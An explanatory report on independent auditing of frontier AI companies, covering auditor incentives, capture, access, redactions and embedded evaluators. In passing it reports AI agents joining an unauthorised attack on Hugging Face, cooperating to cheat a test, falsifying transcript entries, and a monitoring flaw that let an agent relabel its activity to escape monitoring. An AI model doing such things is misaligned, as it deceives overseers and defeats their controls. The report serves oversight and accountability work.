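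Real auditors also care about their reputations and doing the job properly, so the inequality overstates the danger in many cases. It also leaves out unconscious leniency. But it does apply to auditors who charge nothing. A nonprofit that refuses fees may still want access to next year's model, because its research, influence and appeal to donors depend on it. For such a group, V is the value of being invited back. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that stopping payment from depending on results is not enough.

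### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves.

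The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left about half of them under the old system. For the other half they changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, which the researchers called back-checks.
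- In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put them to make a factory look compliant without reporting suspiciously low pollution.

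Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's readings in the two groups, so it came from the rules rather than better auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction.

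A developer that picks its auditor has the same power over it as a factory owner in Gujarat, and probably more, because there are so few developers to work for. The methods are harder to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney a few weeks later and compare it with a numerical limit. AI auditors have few agreed limits, and a second team might disagree with the first only because it used different prompts, so it would be hard to prove that an auditor had been lenient.

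Random assignment also works only if auditors are roughly interchangeable. Randomly assigning a biosecurity laboratory to investigate whether AI agents could evade monitoring would not improve the audit. Choosing at random among three or four qualified teams for each type of risk might be practical once that many teams exist.

The fall in pollution is probably the trial result least likely to carry over to AI. The regulator in Gujarat could fine a factory or shut it down, so owners had reason to act once it received honest readings. The Belfer Center's study found that frontier developers have left most adverse findings without a documented response, and paying auditors better would not change that by itself. The trial also tested outside selection, pooled pay and back-checks together, so it supports combining them but does not show how much each contributed or whether pooled pay would work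 alone.

### Embedded evaluators and cultural capture

Pooled pay would not stop auditors from becoming friends with the people they audit. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of staff, and METR began work on those terms the next month. Chiodo expects such evaluators to get a badge and a desk, enjoy staff drinks on Friday nights, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which auditors come to share the outlook of the people they check without being bribed or threatened.

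But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also argues for interviews and informal contact, because the staff who run safety systems know things that nobody has written down. It is therefore hard to give auditors the access Chiodo thinks they need without the closeness that worries him.

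SE Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. Under accountants' rules, an auditor would generally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their managers had such a history with the client's management. SE Gyges believes METR would probably fail that test and wants it to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

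The essay also traces METR's indirect financial ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient, under an earlier name, funded the organisation from which METR split off, and it later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. Each intermediary probably weakens any influence Anthropic could have over METR. Still, METR's ban on donations from company employees does not cover a foundation whose donors own part of the company.

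METR says accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and that it discloses the conflicts it cannot remove. Readers who know about a conflict can discount the report, but they have no good way to judge by how much.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One let an agent relabel its own activity, by changing a single setting, so that the monitoring did not cover it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later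 removed from another report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said so at the top.

This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR's reviews are only for appearances. It does not settle the argument about capture, though, because these findings were fairly comfortable to deliver. Security teams usually want to hear about vulnerabilities, and METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk. A much harder test would be for reviewers who eat lunch with the team training a model to find that Anthropic should stop training it.

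Amodei's own precedent also partly supports the critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described examiners who were too deferential to the banks they worked in. Those examiners had legal powers and government salaries, and the banks could not dismiss them. Evaluators without such protection are likely to find it harder to stay independent.

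Anthropic's power to end its arrangement with METR may be the most important objection, though SE Gyges treats it as the least. METR could move its offices, hire more people and refuse free tokens, but it cannot give itself a right to continue the arrangement.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify, she says, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If she is right, even a perfectly independent evaluator would have to rely heavily on judgement. Personal ties would then be more dangerous, since they can sway a judgement more easily than a measurement. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from someone at the campaign group ControlAI, goes further,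 arguing that evaluation organisations are not really independent and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from AI companies.

### Pooled fees, cooling-off periods and accreditation

In a pooled system, much as in Gujarat, developers would pay into a common fund, and a neutral body would choose and pay the auditors. If ten developers each needed one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, the fund would need about $10 million a year plus running costs, which is little for companies of this size. It would be hard to make every developer join, since those with the most to hide could stay out of a voluntary fund.

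Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the auditee to pay for audits at AAL-3, their second-highest assurance level. They also called for progress on alternatives to auditee payment by the end of 2026. Donations have provided some outside funding, but a donor can lose interest, and someone still has to choose the auditor.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits, which reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer or former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, but recognise that a long wait could exclude many of the few people who can do the work. They suggest that a developer's recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. Share ownership raises a similar problem, because many experts own part of a frontier company,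 and former employees may struggle to sell shares that do not trade on a public market. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

Accreditation would help buyers identify competent auditors. The paper proposes a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also proposes training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and may have fewer ties to industry. Cotra's doubts apply here too, because an accreditation body can test whether people know the accepted methods, but much of this field doesn't have any yet. If the body wrote detailed rules now, it might train auditors in techniques that stop working within a year.

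### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation checks auditors only before they start work, so Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects their work afterwards, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit that set standards for frontier auditors, examined samples of their audits, and fined them or withdrew their accreditation for serious failures. A government would have to approve its standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

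Such a body would raise both the chance of being caught and the penalty in the inequality. One inspection method in the proposal is to give a separate auditor the same access and have it repeat the audit, much like a back-check in Gujarat. Developers are unlikely to keep letting a second team in without a legal duty to do so.

The PCAOB's inspection results are a reason to keep expectations modest. Its inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, that is a lot of weak work for a profession with detailed standards and more than twenty years of inspections. Without an inspector, the public would not have had this information.

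Heavy penalties could also do harm. An audit nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not survive a $12 million fine, or a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues expect small auditors might sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where an audit would be most useful. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

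The AI industry, the auditors or a government could also capture the overseer. Under the proposal, the overseer would draw its money from several sources, fill a significant share of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members. That might protect it from pressure by any one group, but governments would have to agree on who sits on the board. Until a legislature creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, insurers, investors and AI companies to pay for independent reviews of audit quality. One measure they propose is whether two auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

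## What auditors are allowed to see and publish

Even an auditor with no ties to a company depends on it for evidence. The company usually decides which models, records and staff the auditor can access, and may also decide how much of the evidence the auditor can publish. In 2026 frontier developers let outsiders see much more than before, but kept a good deal of control over what the public could read.

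### Kinds of access

Security researchers usually sort access by how much of a model an outsider can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses three common labels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and sees only its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings. White-box access covers the weights, the design, the training data and the development documents. These labels suit tests of a model better than audits of a company, because they put the weights and the documents in the same category and leave out conversations with staff.

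An auditor with access only to the public product can test claims about how that product behaves, such as the claim that a chatbot refuses requests about nerve agents. If the auditor signs up as an ordinary customer, the company also has little chance to prepare a special version for the test. But if the chatbot refuses every request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter stopped it from answering.

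To find out whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, the auditor needs a special interface, which might give access to a version without filters, an unreleased model, or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to use grey-box access to test its safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. The auditor still has to trust that the version behind the interface matches the one customers use, unless company records can confirm it.

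Even complete freedom to test a finished model leaves large gaps. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the developer's staff use the model internally. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. Apollo points out that a check of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The point about timing is hard to dispute, although Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this.

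Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, which can help auditors assess why a model did something. Investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face incident, read the reasoning of agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. The agents' actions alone would have been consistent with a misunderstanding. However, written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a model. One question in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes Apollo's current work with OpenAI, is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developer's controls.

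A model's internals are its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. An auditor might use them to check whether a model that gives a reassuring answer also represents internally that it is being tested. Methods for interpreting them are immature, so for now internals are probably better for supporting other evidence than for proving a claim.

Training records include the data, the rewards the developer gave for different behaviour, and intermediate results. They can help auditors judge what caused a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether its training methods reward deception or attempts to get round restrictions. An auditor who sees only the finished model might catch it deceiving someone, but would struggle to tell whether training had taught it to.

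To check claims about the company itself, an auditor needs governance documents such as risk reports, internal reviews and incident logs. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In a note on the two versions of its own review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review had anticipated.

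A company's private documents can also give a different impression from its public ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. This matched the public statement, but only someone with the private report could see how close to two the estimate was. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

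Documents can show that a company has a rule about monitoring its agents. To find out whether anyone follows it, an auditor needs logs or staff who are willing to talk. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots". An interview is fairly weak evidence by itself, because people misremember and may want to protect a colleague or their own job. Interviews may be most useful for learning which records to ask for.

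Less sensitive access is sometimes more useful. A frank interview might help an auditor find out whether managers had overruled the safety team, but a full copy of the model's weights would not.

### How companies protect their secrets

Hurel and colleagues think the security risks of outside access are poorly understood, so cautious developers withhold information that evaluators need. They drew on 39 experts, mostly through three workshops, and list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the work has ended. They rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to access to the computers that run the model. Developers' worries are probably well represented, since Google supported the project and staff from frontier companies took part, though evaluators did too.

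Most of the controls in the paper come from ordinary security practice. Evaluators should get only the access their task requires, for only as long as they need it, and everyone should plan as if an attacker will get in. For example, someone checking a chatbot's refusals might receive a two-week login to one model, with no access to the training data.

The simplest way to protect records that an auditor has to read is to make the auditor read them at the company's office. The Hugging Face investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI will supply the devices and workspace for the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This makes secrets harder to copy, but it may also let the company see what the evaluators search for and infer what they suspect.

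Companies can also sort people into tiers of clearance. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few members of an audit team be allowed to read the most sensitive material. The RUSI researchers want the industry to agree on common access tiers, so that a label would mean the same thing at every company. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some vetting is hard to avoid when people handle secrets, but a company that does the vetting also has a say in who audits it.

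Evaluators have to protect anything they take away. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, one of which involved an endpoint (a point of connection to its computers) that it had exposed by mistake. It considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

These measures leave open what the auditor can publish. Companies usually control this by reserving a right to redact the report, and the effects have varied a lot. METR led or carried out three large assessments in 2026, each under different terms.

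### Four companies, February to March 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the four weeks to 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied confidential information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR does not normally take payment for such assessments.

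METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the confidential information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report about the industry as a whole. It found that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but did not think they could make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to become more plausible in the following months.

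The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was progress, because some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing.

Any company could leave the pilot silently before it had approved the use of its information. The report therefore covers only the four companies that chose to stay, and the public would not know if a fifth had left after reading a harsh private report.

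The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it reported no important gaps beyond those it noted. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also admits its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for disputing a redaction. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good audit practice, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a regulator or a large customer would probably want to know which of the four had the worst monitoring. One reader commented under METR's post that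 "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. After they asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days on site in total. METR took no payment but used the roughly $400,000 in free model credits already mentioned.

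By the end, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. To read all the transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 70 extremely long transcripts a day, which is why the team relied so heavily on AI agents for the analysis. The team concluded that the agents under investigation had cooperated on a large scale, mainly to find ways to cheat on a test. It also found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor therefore can't assume that complete records are accurate.

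OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which the METR team neither saw beforehand nor checked. The team could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

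The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

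SE Gyges's complaints about METR's small staff and revocable access at Anthropic also apply to the August inquiry. Three people had six days to examine a very complicated incident, and they could return to fill the gaps only because OpenAI invited them back.

The investigators say they knew their report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Investors would be alarmed if a company's financial auditor admitted the same.

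The investigators say they still stand by their substantive claims. OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, and they did not want to discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. They describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and consider the inquiry an excellent precedent. OpenAI answered questions during an unusually busy period, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied broader data when the investigators found its first datasets incomplete.

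The return visits do suggest that OpenAI wanted more than a quick endorsement. But the reply is less convincing about scope, because a company that chooses what outsiders investigate can be very open about its models while keeping its own conduct out of the report.

### Anthropic's pace of research, November 2026

METR's November assessment of Anthropic went deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is more than seven times the working days spent on site at OpenAI. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR still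 did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

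As in August, the company could redact anything that was not public. This time it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

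This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI in its research could help competitors copy its methods, which would cost Anthropic money and speed up a race it says it wants to slow down. But almost any good evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same, so Anthropic could use this reason to remove almost any of it.

The redactions are especially damaging because, according to METR, much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts might have read the evidence differently, but they never saw it. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued in a personal capacity that evidence about risk should be transparent, because the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Readers of the METR report have to rely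 on that kind of judgement for its most important conclusions.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

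White openly acknowledges the drawback but offers the MPs no alternative, such as a confidential briefing or a check by a second evaluator. The committee is not a rival developer, so Anthropic's reason applies only if the company fears that the MPs would publish or leak what they saw. A second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules would be less likely to do so, and could at least report whether it interpreted the evidence as METR did.

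### Embedded evaluators

All three assessments had an end date, but the arrangement Amodei proposed in September 2026 would be permanent. He wanted every frontier company to give an outside team "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

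In October, Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, an independent evaluator. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, as well as company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company is also in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

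The November assessment began two months before this announcement, so it may be a poor guide to how Anthropic will use its powers under the new terms. But removing most of the key evidence would be hard to describe as narrow, and the assessment illustrates how a company that has given up its veto could still leave readers with little to check by removing evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models) as assessors. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with the two OpenAI agreements that the assessors have described most fully.

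| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward |
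| Access | Close to that of the company's risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

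METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but only with the access and resources OpenAI agrees to. The two have also tentatively agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Goodfire's role is different because its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI controls what Goodfire does, the work would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions.

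Several researchers complained that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Von Arx told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz considers the work valuable and is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and allowed it without being forced to, but he agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

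OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That access may well be enough to answer the questions OpenAI has set. An assessor with Slack access and free movement could also find problems OpenAI hasn't thought to ask about, which is a large part of the reason to embed assessors.

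The limits on whom Apollo's team can talk to look particularly hard to defend. The team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who believes managers have ignored a warning would probably stay silent if OpenAI had to be told first.

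### Who can redact, delay or block a finding

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for logs that prove it. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could not publish what the engineer said, but it could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also gives the company control over whether Apollo can publish the evidence least likely to be in company files.

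Transluce controls the text of its own report, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide the findings that matter most. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, it could not tell the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would still receive the full findings. The committee has some authority over the company, but outsiders would have to trust it to act on the findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle them.

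Companies can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's September principles would give developers a chance to fix problems before assessors publish them, and its November programme includes disclosure periods. Security researchers often delay publishing software flaws so that criminals cannot use them before the company has repaired them. A short delay makes sense when an assessor finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards, but it is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a company has underestimated a risk, since publishing that does not help an attacker.

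The right to describe missing evidence may be the most useful protection that evaluators have won so far. Apollo calls it "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The right does not restore the evidence, and readers still have to trust the evaluator's account of what is missing. But if METR had lacked this right, its November report would have given an estimate of about two with no sign that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

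## How evidence becomes a conclusion

An auditor with good access may collect thousands of test results, a folder of internal documents and notes from a dozen interviews. Readers of the audit report mostly want to know whether the company's claim is true. Getting from the evidence to an answer takes several steps, and the audit can go wrong at any of them.

### The steps of an assessment

The auditor first turns the claim into something that evidence could contradict. The chatbot company's claim might become "the version now on sale gives usable instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases when ordinary users ask how to make a nerve agent." No test can show that 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, treats the acceptable failure rate as a value judgement to make publicly and in advance, like aviation's limit of one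 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see results, because otherwise an auditor could pick whichever measure gave the expected answer.

Next the auditor chooses tests. Some abilities, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, are too dangerous to test directly, so the auditor needs a proxy task, a safer task that calls for similar skills. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from computer security. Evaluators would test whether a model could help an amateur attack critical infrastructure by giving it capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player searches for a string of text hidden in a target system. These exercises are easy to mark, but the evaluator still has to show that success at them predicts success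 in real attacks. The evaluator also needs to know how well amateurs and trained beginners do without the model. The paper warns that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly.

If the company claims that its model lacks an ability, the auditor has to try hard to draw that ability out, a process researchers call elicitation. A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed with better prompts, a web browser, or extra training on worked examples. For the most serious threats, Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators continue until no known technique seems likely to bring a large improvement. They also suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin, because a hostile state may still have better training data than the evaluator.

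Documents and interviews can matter as much as tests, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were uninformative because the model scored close to the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "<50% chance". All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

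METR noticed this because it had the questionnaire. It also noticed that staff were told the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. Five of the 16 staff first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure.

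The auditor then looks for evidence on the other side. METR pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. But METR also had evidence in Anthropic's favour that was not in the company's report, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6. The model had also been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science.

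Before publication, the company gets a chance to correct mistakes. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. The exchange also led to a correction of Anthropic's claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold, since one had never directly answered the question. Brundage and colleagues want the audit record to include the company's objections and the auditor's replies, so readers can judge whether the company corrected the facts or softened the conclusion. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, but it could have vetoed the entire review under the terms at the time.

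In its final opinion, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". For the main claims, it separately assessed the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether it agreed. This format is good because a reader who saw only that METR agreed would not learn that the company's argument had failed. Brundage and colleagues also want every report to list what the auditor left out and why.

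### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that shows which evidence supports which part of a claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that something is safe. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers and aerospace firms now use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that a safety case must argue that the system is safe enough in a particular setting, not only that the company followed a standard or used the latest tests.

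The template by Goemans and colleagues breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. It also lists defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. A small case for the chatbot could have this top claim: "The chatbot on sale does not give people untrained in chemistry usable help in making a nerve agent."

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
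| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests for instructions almost never succeed | 2,995 randomly chosen requests, none of which got a usable answer | The requests are unlike those that real users make |
| People who try to get round the safeguards fail too | Three weeks of attempts by outside specialists | Someone with more time or a new trick succeeds |
| Customers get the same model and filters that the auditor tested | Deployment records, spot checks of the live product, interviews with engineers | The company loosens a filter, or runs another version for some customers |

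The step from the three sub-claims to the top claim also needs defending. A user might split the work into 20 harmless-looking chemistry questions, none of which would count as a request for instructions. All three sub-claims could then be true while the top claim is false.

Small doubts also add up. If an auditor is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and leave probabilities to later research.

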